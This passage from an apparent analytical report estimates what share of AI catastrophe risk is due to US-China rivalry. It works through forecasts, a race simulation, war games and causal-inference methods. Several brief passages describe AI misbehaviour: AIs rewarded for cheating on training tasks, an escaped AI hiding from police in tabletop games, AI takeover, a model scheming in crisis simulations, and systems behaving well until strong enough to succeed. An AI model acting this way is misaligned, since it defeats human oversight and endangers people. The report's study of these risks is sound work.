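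It is harder to say how much of the reduction comes from ending rivalry. The closest step is from Plan B to Plan A, in which a US government that already cares about the danger gains the cooperation of other countries. In the steps from Plan E to Plan B, a company's staff, then its leaders, then the US government become more willing to act, which need not involve any change in relations with China. International cooperation would account for 8 of the 68 points if the risk under Plan B were 15%, and for 43 if it were 50%.

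Even the step from Plan B to Plan A combines two changes, one of which is an increase in the time for safety work from 1–3 years to ten. The effect of losing that time should be attributed to rivalry if fear of China is what prevents the United States from waiting ten years, but not if Americans would be too impatient to wait that long anyway. The lead of 2–9 months in Plan C is similarly ambiguous because it is a lead over the nearest competitor, which will usually be American if the leading companies are as close as Amodei says.

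### The agreement in AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its scenario, in which Washington and Beijing agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, discussed it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. According to the interview, the team does not expect the scenario to come true and gives an agreement of this kind a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the agreement happens.

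To calculate a fraction, we also need Kokotajlo's estimate of the overall risk. Timewell (2026), a column for companies that use AI, reports that he gave a figure of 70% in another interview. The column explains that he meant the probability of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, which is close to what this report means by AI catastrophe. Extinction is only one possible form of such a catastrophe, though many readers took 70% as the probability of extinction.

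His risk without an agreement follows from these figures. If q is the probability of an agreement, the overall risk is

70% = q × 15% + (1 − q) × risk without an agreement

| | If q is 5% | If q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without an agreement | 73% | 84% |
| Reduction due to an agreement | 58 points | 69 points |
| Relative risk | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Attributable fraction, with q as it is now | 79% | 79% |
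| Attributable fraction if there is certain to be no agreement | 79% | 82% |

The fourth row is the same in both columns because (70 − 15)/70 doesn't depend on q. If the figures describe real effects, making an agreement one percentage point more likely would lower the overall risk by about 0.6 or 0.7 points.

The 70% estimate of the risk without an agreement is second-hand, but the result doesn't depend on it much. In the podcast, Kokotajlo said people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. If the risk without an agreement is above 50%, the fraction is above (50 − 15)/50, or 70%.

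The two risks may not cover exactly the same outcomes. Kokotajlo worries about a dictator using AI to seize permanent power as well as about AI taking power for itself, and his 15% for a "total catastrophe" may include some risk of dictatorship. If dictatorship accounted for 5 of the 15 points, the risk of AI catastrophe with an agreement would be 10%, and the fraction would rise from 79% to 86%. A more serious uncertainty is that the estimates are one forecaster's judgements about a situation nobody has experienced.

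### A simulation in which racing comes out slightly ahead

In one simulation from 2024, the United States does a little better by racing China than by dropping out. The simulation assigns a value of 0 to human extinction and 1 to a future in which an international consortium builds advanced AI safely and without hurry. It then draws the uncertain quantities at random many times. The averages of the inputs are:

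| What happens | Risk of existential catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The countries race and the United States wins | 10% | 0.95 |
| The countries race and China wins | 20% | 0.80 |
| The United States drops out and China builds AI alone | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international consortium builds AI | 2% | 1.00 |

Dropping out is worth 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Racing is worth about 0.75, which implies that the United States wins 53% of the races:

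0.53 × (0.90 × 0.95) + 0.47 × (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.75

The risk of catastrophe in a race is therefore 0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 20%, or 14.7%, almost the same as the 15% if the United States drops out. Racing is still the better option in the simulation because the author considers a future led by the United States somewhat better than one led by China.

The attributable fraction is (14.7 − 15)/14.7, or −2%, if the reference scenario is an American withdrawal, and (14.7 − 2)/14.7, or 86%, if it is the consortium.

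The author also compared proposing the consortium with racing, assuming that China would build AI alone if the proposal failed. Proposing it was worse for the United States than racing if the chance of success was 10%, but better if it was 20%. The break-even point is about 13%. For someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe, and doesn't mind which country leads afterwards, it is 2% or 3%.

One critic objected that the simulation assumes China is certain to win if the United States doesn't race. When one side in a race speeds up, the other tends to as well, so China might slow down if the United States did. The author accepted this. Kokotajlo gives another reason to expect China to slow down: its progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too. The critic also thought that China would be safer building AI without a race than the United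 States would be in one. If China's risk without a race were 8%, the fraction would be 46% instead of −2%. Racing was harmful in the critic's own model, and only contrived inputs could reverse that result.

Another objection changes the estimate in the opposite direction. The simulation assumes that China is about a year behind, but it draws each country's date for building advanced AI separately from a range spanning decades, so China often wins by many years. In reality the two countries face the same technical obstacles, and if AI is easy to build, it will be easy for both. A one-year lead should therefore decide the race more often than it does in the simulation. If the United States won 90% of the time, the risk in a race would be 11%, and the fraction of risk due to rivalry, compared with dropping out, would be −36%.

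The inputs were also meant to represent a typical reader's views. The author's own estimates were much more pessimistic, at about 60% overall, mostly from futures with a race, and about 45% without one. These give an attributable fraction of (60 − 45)/60, or 25%. Of all these estimates, this pair compares a race with no race most directly, but the author offered it in passing and did not describe the world without a race in any detail.

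### The estimates side by side

| Author | Date | Outcome | Period | Contrast | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of great-power war | 2022 | Existential disaster from war (1–2%) | To 2100 | None for AI | None |
| 80,000 Hours | Undated | Existential catastrophe directly due to war (0.05–2%) | Next century | None for AI | None |
| Simulation of a US-China race | 2024 | Existential catastrophe | When advanced AI arrives | Race, or the United States drops out | −2% |
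| The same simulation | 2024 | Existential catastrophe | When advanced AI arrives | Race, or an international consortium | 86% |
| The simulation's author, personal view | 2024 | Existential catastrophe | When advanced AI arrives | Present prospects, or no race | 25% |
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | AI takeover | When advanced AI arrives | Present prospects, or strong international cooperation | 0% to 91% |
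| Kokotajlo, from 80,000 Hours and Timewell | 2026 | AI takes control, or "total catastrophe" | When advanced AI arrives | Present prospects, or a verified agreement | 79% |

The high fractions all come from comparisons with organised international cooperation, and the low ones from comparisons with something short of that. The estimates also differ on how dangerous AI is, but this affects the fraction less than the choice of reference scenario does. The simulation puts the risk in a race at only 14.7% and Kokotajlo puts it at 70%, yet the two give similar fractions when the alternative is cooperation.

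The estimates for AI also differ from those for war in how they treat time. They concern what happens when very advanced AI arrives, whenever that is, so a ten-year delay doesn't lower them unless people use that time to make AI safer.

### An agreement is not the same as an end to rivalry

Kokotajlo's agreement would leave much of the US-China rivalry in place, so his 79% can't be read as the share of the risk due to that rivalry. The agreement would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed, either through a remote switch or because the centres stood on foreign soil. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that troops could destroy the machines without starting a world war. Governments that trusted each other would not need this arrangement. Kokotajlo compares the relationship to that between the United States and the Soviet Union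 in the Second World War, when they planned military operations together while Soviet spies tried to learn the secrets of the American atomic bomb.

Some of the remaining 15% may therefore be due to rivalry. Kokotajlo's second-greatest worry about the agreement is that it might break down, for example because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. His greatest worry is that regulators might approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the first years, which could happen even if the countries were on good terms.

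The agreement would also remove dangers that don't come from rivalry between states. It would require companies to publish how they train their most powerful systems and would let other companies catch up, so that no single firm could control an army of superhuman AIs. Companies would also have time to fix faults they now tolerate. For instance, some training tasks can't be solved honestly, so AIs are rewarded for cheating. According to Kokotajlo, companies try to find and remove such tasks but don't make this their top priority because they are racing each other. Better relations between the US and China would not necessarily change this.

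The benefit of an agreement also depends on how long safety work takes. Kokotajlo thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure that human researchers could do it in ten. He hopes that they could use the first part of the decade to build trustworthy AIs of about human ability, and that huge numbers of these could solve the rest of the problem in a few years. Someone who thought three months would be enough could agree with him about US-China relations and still expect little benefit from an agreement.

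The comparison also reflects political will. The AI Futures Project sketches three alternatives in which the United States keeps racing. In the first, companies go as fast as they can. In the second, the country gives up a few months of its lead for safety, and in the third it also sabotages Chinese projects. Negotiations fail in all three because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance with a deal. A different American president might allow those checks even if the two countries were just as hostile to each other.

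Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. That order would give China more reason to take the request seriously, and the benefits would start before any deal. If he is right, the American government could achieve some of the risk reduction by itself.

We can still use his figures to estimate the effect of rivalry if we add a guess about how much rivalry reduces the chance of an agreement. Suppose that ending the rivalry would raise this chance to 40%, and that rivalry affected the risk in no other way. The risk without rivalry would then be:

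- If the present chance of an agreement is 5%: 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 73% = 50%
- If the present chance is 20%: 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 84% = 56%

Compared with his overall 70%, rivalry would account for 29% of the risk in the first case and 20% in the second. These fractions are far below 79% because two friendly governments might still decide not to limit AI. Rivalry itself would account for 79% only if ending it made an agreement certain. The 40% matters most for this question, but it is invented, and neither Kokotajlo nor Greenblatt estimates it.

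The calculation also leaves out the other ways rivalry affects the risk. Rivalry's share would be higher if it made companies skip tests even in futures without an agreement, and lower if it improved their security.

### A conditional forecast is not a causal effect

Kokotajlo's 15% also may not accurately measure what an agreement would do. It is a conditional forecast, the probability of catastrophe in futures where an agreement happens. To measure the agreement's effect, we would need the probability of catastrophe if somebody brought about an agreement in all futures, including those where governments would not have reached one by themselves. The two probabilities differ if whatever leads to the agreement also affects the risk, just as the pace of AI progress can confound an estimate for rivalry.

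An AI accident that killed several thousand people might lead governments to reach an agreement. It might also make companies more careful, even without one. Futures with an agreement would then be safer partly because the accident had made companies more careful.

A serious incident could also have the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Each game covers about a year, starting a few months before AI takes over AI research, and superintelligent AI usually exists by the end. In about four of the games, the governments agreed to shut down the most advanced projects because an AI had escaped. When those games ended, the AI was still moving between laptops on the internet and hiding from the police, and the United States, China or both were running secret projects on smuggled chips. An agreement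 in such a future would be a sign of great danger.

The table shows both possibilities with invented numbers. An incident happens in 20% of futures. Governments reach an agreement in 60% of the futures with an incident and 5% of those without one, so the overall chance of an agreement is 16%.

| Incident | Agreement | Share of futures | Risk if the incident makes companies careful | Risk if the incident leaves a dangerous AI at large |
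|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12% | 10% | 50% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 30% | 70% |
| No | Yes | 4% | 30% | 20% |
| No | No | 76% | 50% | 40% |

The agreement lowers the risk by 20 points in every comparison between similar futures, and the overall risk is 42.8% in both versions. To find the causal effect, we give every future an agreement and leave the frequency of incidents at 20%. In the first version the risk becomes

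0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

and the second version also gives 26%. The correct attributable fraction is therefore (42.8 − 26)/42.8, or 39%, in both.

A forecast conditional on an agreement gives a different result, because 12 of the 16 futures with an agreement also had an incident. It therefore gives the incident case a weight of 75% instead of 20%, and the no-incident case 25% instead of 80%.

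| | Companies become careful | A dangerous AI is at large |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in futures with an agreement | 15% | 42.5% |
| Risk in futures without one | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| Apparent attributable fraction | 65% | 1% |
| Correct attributable fraction | 39% | 39% |

A forecaster who used the conditional risk would exaggerate the value of an agreement in the first version and think it almost worthless in the second, though every probability they gave could be accurate. Kokotajlo's 15% could be subject to either error or both, since he didn't say what would have brought about the agreement he had in mind.

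Forecasters can reduce the problem by estimating the risk separately for futures with and without an incident and then averaging the estimates with the same weights, as in the calculation that led to 26%. They would have to do this for every important common cause, including a change of president, a recession and a breakthrough in AI safety research. A simpler way is to specify how the agreement comes about, for example by asking forecasters to suppose that both leaders decide on it next month for domestic reasons, with no new information about the dangers of AI.

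In about ten of the tabletop exercises, the organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to attempt a deal like the one in AI 2040. Kokotajlo reports that these games went much better on average than the others. Because the organisers set the agreement in advance, an escaped AI could not have caused it, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than to a conditional forecast.

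Some still ended badly. In one, the governments limited computing power but didn't require companies to reveal what they used it for. Alignment research made little progress over several years, and then a new American administration abandoned the limits and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this sort of outcome roughly twice, which would be a fifth of a very small sample.

The games are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because whoever played the AI systems chose whether they were aligned, and this choice often determined whether humanity survived. Players can learn from a game how an agreement might come about or fail, but not how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo's risk estimates, with or without an agreement, depend heavily on that difficulty.

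## What can be estimated when there are no data?

In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking habits and then tracked which of them died. By 1954, 36 of the men had died of lung cancer, and all 36 had smoked. Researchers followed the doctors for 50 years. They could compare the smokers with thousands of non-smokers and test their conclusions again with each year's deaths.

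Researchers have no AI catastrophes to count and no world without great-power rivalry to compare with ours. If a catastrophe happened, it would probably be the only one, so they couldn't check their first estimate against later cases.

### One world, already exposed

Estimating an effect requires both exposed and unexposed cases, a condition epidemiologists call positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as the assumption that people with every combination of confounding variables have some chance of being in either group. If all older factory workers smoked, for example, a study of factory workers could not show how smoking affects the older ones.

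The paper includes a small invented data set in which all 15 people in one subgroup are exposed. Perhaps people like these can never avoid the exposure, just as someone without a uterus can never become pregnant. Or perhaps 1% of them do avoid it, and the sample happened to include none of those. A random group of 15 would then contain no unexposed person about 86% of the time, so we can't tell from this sample which explanation is right. A larger sample would help only in the second case.

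We have only one world, so we can't collect a larger sample to study the effect of rivalry. Zivich and his co-authors note that the two problems become the same when the sample is the whole population, as it is here. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that researchers can at least partly check positivity in their data, which they can't do for some other assumptions. For rivalry, positivity is easy to check, and it doesn't hold.

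We can't isolate the effect of rivalry from history, because there have been no years with both powerful AI and little rivalry. The United States and China were on better terms in 2000, but AI was then far too weak to cause a catastrophe. Comparing 2000 with 2026 would confuse the effect of the rivalry with that of 26 years of technical progress.

Zivich and colleagues describe three ways to proceed when people in some subgroup can never be unexposed: leave that subgroup out, ask a different question, or use a model to fill in what is missing. But the first two work only if some other subgroup has both exposed and unexposed people. Otherwise the data can show only what happens under the exposures people actually have. For rivalry that would be P1, and we can't measure even that with no catastrophes to count. *Causal inference concepts applied to three observational studies*, which is about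 vaccine research, says that when everyone is in the same group, an estimate of the effect depends on untestable modelling assumptions.

### What each assumption adds

If P1 is 20% and rivalry is certain to continue, P is also 20%. The attributable fraction is then (20 − P0)/20, where P0 is the only unknown. The table shows how far some possible assumptions narrow the range of P0.

| Assumption | Possible P0 | Attributable fraction |
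|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −400% to 100% |
| Rivalry doesn't lower the overall risk | 0% to 20% | 0% to 100% |
| The same, and a risk of at least 5% would remain without rivalry | 5% to 20% | 0% to 75% |
| Rivalry changes the outcome in at most one future in ten | 10% to 30% | −50% to 50% |
| The same, and rivalry doesn't lower the overall risk | 10% to 20% | 0% to 50% |

Even researchers with good data would do little better than the first row if they made no assumptions. According to *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021), the possible range for an effect tends to be wide, and always includes zero, if researchers assume nothing about confounders they haven't measured.

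Suppose half of a population smokes, and 20% of the smokers and 5% of the non-smokers fall ill. We don't know how many of the non-smokers would have fallen ill if they had smoked, so the risk if everyone smoked could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. By the same reasoning, the risk if nobody smoked could be from 2.5% to 52.5%. Smoking could therefore lower the risk by up to 42.5 percentage points or raise it by up to 57.5, a range of 100 points. The range in the rivalry example is also 100 points wide, from a reduction of 80 points to an increase of 20.

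Unlike forecasters of AI catastrophe, Doll and Hill had good reason to make a stronger assumption. They could check whether smokers and non-smokers of the same age and occupation were alike in other ways, and then use the non-smokers' death rate to estimate what the smokers' rate would have been if they had not smoked.

The assumptions in the table need other support. Someone who thinks fear of spies and sabotage makes AI much safer will reject the second row. The 5% in the third row is easier to defend if the reference scenario is better relations without an agreement than if it is a strict halt lasting the whole forecast period. Without an agreement, companies would still compete and could still build something they couldn't control.

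The fourth row adapts an approach that *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* attributes to Bonvini and Kennedy, who limit the proportion of people whom unmeasured confounding can affect. Here the limit is on the proportion of futures that rivalry can affect. If a forecaster believes that in nine futures out of ten the difficulty of making AI safe decides the outcome whatever the two governments do, then rivalry can change the risk by at most 10 percentage points in either direction. Many AI researchers would find it easier to judge this proportion than to imagine a peaceful history of US-China relations.

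People who disagree about China can often agree on a wide range, because it depends on few assumptions. To get a single number, someone has to state P0 itself.

### When both risks are guesses

Suppose a forecaster puts P1 at 20% and P0 at 15%, which gives an attributable fraction of 25%. If each guess could be off by 5 percentage points in either direction, the fraction could be anywhere from −33% to 60%.

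| | P1 | P0 | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 15% | 20% | (15 − 20) / 15 = −33% |
| Central | 20% | 15% | (20 − 15) / 20 = 25% |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | (25 − 10) / 25 = 60% |

An error of 5 points is small for this subject, but here it leaves open whether rivalry raises the risk at all. The extremes are unlikely, though. If every combination of values within these limits is equally likely, the fraction is negative one time in eight, above 50% one time in sixteen, and between 0% and 50% otherwise.

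The same errors matter more when the risks are lower. If a forecaster puts P1 at 7% and P0 at 5%, and each estimate could be off by up to 5 points, rivalry's share of the risk could be anywhere from −400% to 100%, which is no better than assuming nothing.

The errors in P1 and P0 are probably correlated, not independent as assumed so far. Someone who overestimates how hard it is to control AI will set both too high. If both guesses are off by the same number of points, the fraction ranges from 20% (when the risks are 25% and 20%) to 33% (when they are 15% and 10%). If both are off by the same proportion, the fraction stays at 25%. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about the fraction than about either risk, so it may be better to ask directly what proportion of the risk would disappear without rivalry.

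This doesn't help with errors about the rivalry itself. A forecaster who is wrong about whether American companies would slow down if they stopped fearing China will misjudge P0, but the mistake won't affect their estimate of P1.

### How climate scientists simulate the missing world

Climate scientists publish attributable fractions for single heatwaves, even though they have only one planet and people have already warmed it. The United Nations climate panel (IPCC 2007) gives the formula as 1 − P0/P1 and credits it to Allen's *Liability for climate change* (2003). The formula used here reduces to the same expression when the exposure is certain to be present.

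Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied it to the hot summer described earlier. They defined the event as a summer whose average temperature, over much of Europe and the Mediterranean, was at least 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. Only the summer of 2003 had passed this threshold since records began in 1851. They then used a climate model to estimate how often summers would pass it with and without human influence.

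Their best estimate was that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely, which gives a fraction of 75%. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of two to ten times as likely, or 50% to 90%. The relative risk is very uncertain, but its lowest value is 2, so there is little doubt that human influence accounts for at least half of the risk. The forecaster who put P1 at 20% and P0 at 15% has a relative risk of only 1.33, so a much smaller error can make the fraction negative.

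The simulated world is the weak point in climate science as well. Slides from the University of Oxford label P0 as more uncertain than P1. But climate scientists have good grounds for simulating it. The physics of heat and air is the same whether or not people burn coal, and researchers have tested their models against events they didn't choose. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA predicted that its dust and gas would cool the world by about half a degree, and they did. Climate scientists also have temperature records from the nineteenth century, when human influence was much smaller.

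Even so, the IPCC listed several limits to the 2003 result. It applies to a whole summer over a large region, and a shorter or more local heatwave would need a more detailed model. Stott and his co-authors also assumed that summers had become warmer but not more variable. There was some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable, which could also have made extreme heat more likely.

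Epidemiologists have begun to do something similar when their data contain no unexposed people of a certain kind. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) combines a statistical model for the people the data cover with a simulation, based on outside knowledge, for the rest. According to the paper, the resulting ranges are not ordinary confidence intervals, because they also reflect uncertainty about the simulation. The estimates are only as reliable as the outside knowledge. A simulation of blood pressure can draw on laboratory studies and decades of trials, but nobody has an equally well-tested account of how the United States and China would treat superintelligence if they were friends.

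### Why war games can't yet do the same

A war game might seem like a substitute for the climate model. Organisers could run one set of games in which the two countries are rivals and another in which they aren't, then count the disasters in each.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs games about crises involving AGI. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team held 52 two-hour games in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per game.

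*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games that used the same scenario, in which players must recommend a course of action to the US president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks the government for help because it has passed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

The players' advice depended on what they believed about AI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow Chinese progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to act so fast that it would have to bypass its usual procedures.

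The games are good evidence that beliefs about AI affect how people respond to a rival, but they provide neither P1 nor P0. China is a rival in every game. The games also end when the players give their advice, so nobody finds out whether that advice would have led to a catastrophe. If the organisers added an ending, they would have to decide how dangerous the AI was. Running 5,000 games instead of 52 would measure the players' reactions more precisely, but it still wouldn't provide P1 or P0.

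Mathematical models have a similar weakness. In the simplest version of RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Letting the two countries play repeatedly makes the competition worse, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a safe pace is possible because the players can respond to each other over time. Climate scientists can test conflicting models against the temperature record, but there is no record of races to superintelligence to test these models against.

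Some researchers have replaced the human players with AI models, which can play thousands of games cheaply. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in charge of fictional states in a nuclear crisis. Anthropic's Claude managed escalation much as a skilled human leader might, OpenAI's GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Google's Gemini schemed. The paper argues that such games could become a powerful tool once researchers know where the models reason like people and where they don't. Until then, the choice of model could determine the result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also had AI models play out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate.

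Games would be more useful if they had a record of correct predictions. Organisers could ask players how China and the leading American companies will react to the next chip restriction, write down the answers, and compare them with what happens. Past events make poor tests because human players remember them and AI players have probably read about them. Games that passed many such tests could support an estimate of how companies and governments would behave without the rivalry, but they would not show how hard it is to control a superintelligent system.

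### How reliable is expert judgement?

Nearly all published estimates come from the opinions of people who have thought about the problem. Experts have a poor record of forecasting ordinary political questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and found that, on average, they did little better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. He later identified "superforecasters", who forecast much better than others, but most of their questions concerned the following year or so.

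Estimates of the chance of unprecedented events have a mixed record. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA had never lost a space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that engineers had put the chance of losing one at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers, who were under pressure to keep to a schedule, had put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were roughly right about something that had never happened. They had worked with the parts and seen some of them fail in tests.

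People who work closely with AI systems may have some of the engineers' advantage when judging how often such systems misbehave, but they have no similar experience of a world without US-China rivalry. We also know who was right about the shuttle only because NASA kept flying it.

Political forecasts are harder to score because people react to them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The number stayed below ten. Kennedy may have misjudged the danger, or fears like his may have helped produce the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

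Forecasters disagree by large factors about the risk of AI catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both groups also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The specialists expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason to trust their risk estimates less, though it doesn't show that those estimates are too low.

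Waiting will do little to show which forecasters of catastrophe are better. Suppose one forecaster says 5%, another says 20%, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave this outcome a probability of 95% and the second gave it 80%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An estimate of P0 is even harder to check because, if the rivalry continues, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

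Estimating P0 also requires two kinds of knowledge, and few people have both. A specialist on Chinese politics may know whether Beijing would accept inspections, and a machine-learning researcher may know whether two more years would help make AI safe. Asking each for the attributable fraction makes both guess about the other's field. It would be better to ask each about the steps they understand, using the same reference scenario, and then combine the answers.

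### Measuring steps short of catastrophe

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about. A trial that counted heart attacks might take ten years, so they may first measure blood pressure, which changes within weeks. They call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a similar approach to AI. It looks for measurable intermediate quantities instead of estimating the probability of extinction, and it requires separate evidence for each step from the first failure to a permanent catastrophe.

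Comparing individual model releases could partly solve the problem of positivity for rivalry. The world is never free of rivalry, but the pressure varies from month to month, and some American models come out just after a strong Chinese one while others don't.

| Measure | Possible comparison | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of outside testing before a release | Releases soon after a strong Chinese model, and other releases | Companies may have moved their testing to an earlier stage |
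| Safety rules that a government weakens or postpones | Months of high and low tension | The rules might not have prevented a catastrophe |
| Time and money spent on protecting model weights | Before and after a company learns of foreign spying | Better security may also keep out independent researchers |
| Time taken to answer the other government's questions about an AI incident | Before and after the new official dialogue begins | A prompt answer may be false |

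Such comparisons need care because strong Chinese and American releases may fall in the same month. They also measure the effect of somewhat more or less rivalry, which may be much smaller than the effect of ending it.

Measurements could replace some of the guesswork. In the earlier example, researchers might find evidence of how often companies take shortcuts with rivalry (80%) and, with more difficulty, without it (40%). They would still have to use judgement to estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without shortcuts.

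A surrogate can also improve while the outcome it stands in for gets worse. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

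A similar mistake could happen with AI. Suppose better relations with China led a company to double its testing time. If the company then felt confident enough to give its AI systems control of the company's computers, the risk might go up even though testing time had increased. A surrogate can also leave out other ways that rivalry affects risk. If rivalry shortens tests but improves security, a study of testing alone will make rivalry look more harmful than it is.

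Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks because many trials have measured both. Nobody can validate a surrogate for AI catastrophe in this way. Researchers could check one against lesser harms, for example by finding out whether companies that test for longer have fewer cases of AI agents breaking into other people's systems. They would then have to assume that whatever prevents small incidents also prevents the largest ones, which may be false if the most dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough to succeed.

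### Is a rough number better than none?

People who refuse to give a number still have to decide what to do about rivalry. A foundation that spends nothing on diplomacy with China is acting as if rivalry mattered little or nobody could do anything about it. Without numbers, two advisers may also fail to notice that they disagree, because both call rivalry a "major driver" of the risk when one means a tenth of it and the other means two thirds. If they write down P1, P0 and the reference scenario, they can find out whether they disagree about China, about AI or only about the meaning of "major".

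Forecasters can also use numbers to test how much each assumption matters. In the example with guesses of 20% and 15%, a forecaster who wanted to know whether rivalry raises the risk at all would learn more by studying what companies would do without rivalry than by refining an estimate of the total risk.

The case against publishing an estimate is that people remember the number and forget the assumptions, as many readers of Doll and Peto's cancer figures did. An estimate of "25%, but possibly −33% or 60%" will probably appear in a newspaper as "a quarter of AI risk comes from rivalry with China". Other forecasters may then shift their own estimates towards the published one, so a later survey might find agreement that comes from a single guess. Advocates can also choose the reference scenario that gives the answer they want. Unlike weather forecasters, who learn about their mistakes the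 next day, people who estimate an attributable fraction for AI catastrophe will have nobody to correct them.

Kempkey and colleagues are reluctant to put a number on loss of control. That makes sense when others will quote the figure, but it is less convincing as a rule for private analysis, where an analyst can use rough numbers to expose a contradiction and then discard them.

On balance, a range is worth publishing if its author states the reference scenario, the period and the assumptions that produce each end. Nothing observed so far could justify publishing a single percentage, such as 25% rather than 10% or 40%.

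### A large share doesn't make rivalry the best thing to work on

Even a precise estimate of rivalry's share of the risk would not measure how easily anyone can reduce the rivalry. Ageing accounts for a huge share of deaths from cancer and heart disease, but a health minister with a limited budget will usually save more lives by taxing cigarettes than by trying to slow ageing.

Here is an invented example. The risk of AI catastrophe is 20%. Rivalry accounts for 40% of that risk, or 8 percentage points, and a certain technical flaw accounts for 10%, or 2 points. A foundation can afford one of two programmes, but not both. The first is unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, which have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the rivalry. The second is research that has a 1 in 100 chance of removing the flaw.

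| Programme | Points at stake | Chance of success | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 points |
| Research | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.02 points |

The research does two and a half times as much good as the talks, although rivalry accounts for four times as much of the risk. The talks would be the better choice if their chance of success were above 1 in 400.

The foundation doesn't need a precise attributable fraction to make this decision. If it knows only that rivalry accounts for between 0% and 75% of the risk, the range in the third row of the table of assumptions, then rivalry contributes at most 15 points. The talks would therefore lower the risk by at most 0.015 points, and the research is still better. The foundation would learn more from studying the talks' chance of success than from improving the estimate of rivalry's share. If that chance were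 1 in 100 instead, the talks would be better whenever rivalry accounted for more than 10% of the risk, so the size of the share would matter a great deal to the decision.

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that when nobody has any idea which problems are easier to solve, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to how much risk each contributes. This is hard to apply to rivalry, because its share of the risk overlaps with those of other problems, so the shares would add up to more than the whole budget. We also know something about how hard rivalries are to end, since the Cold War lasted more than 40 years despite many attempts to ease it.

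A government can often reduce the harm from a rivalry without ending it, as the United States did when it shared nuclear safeguards with the Soviet Union. A working channel for reporting AI incidents, or an exchange of research on controlling AI, might remove part of the risk at low cost. To judge such a measure, the two governments would need to know how much it would lower the risk while they remained rivals, which they can't work out from rivalry's total share of the risk.
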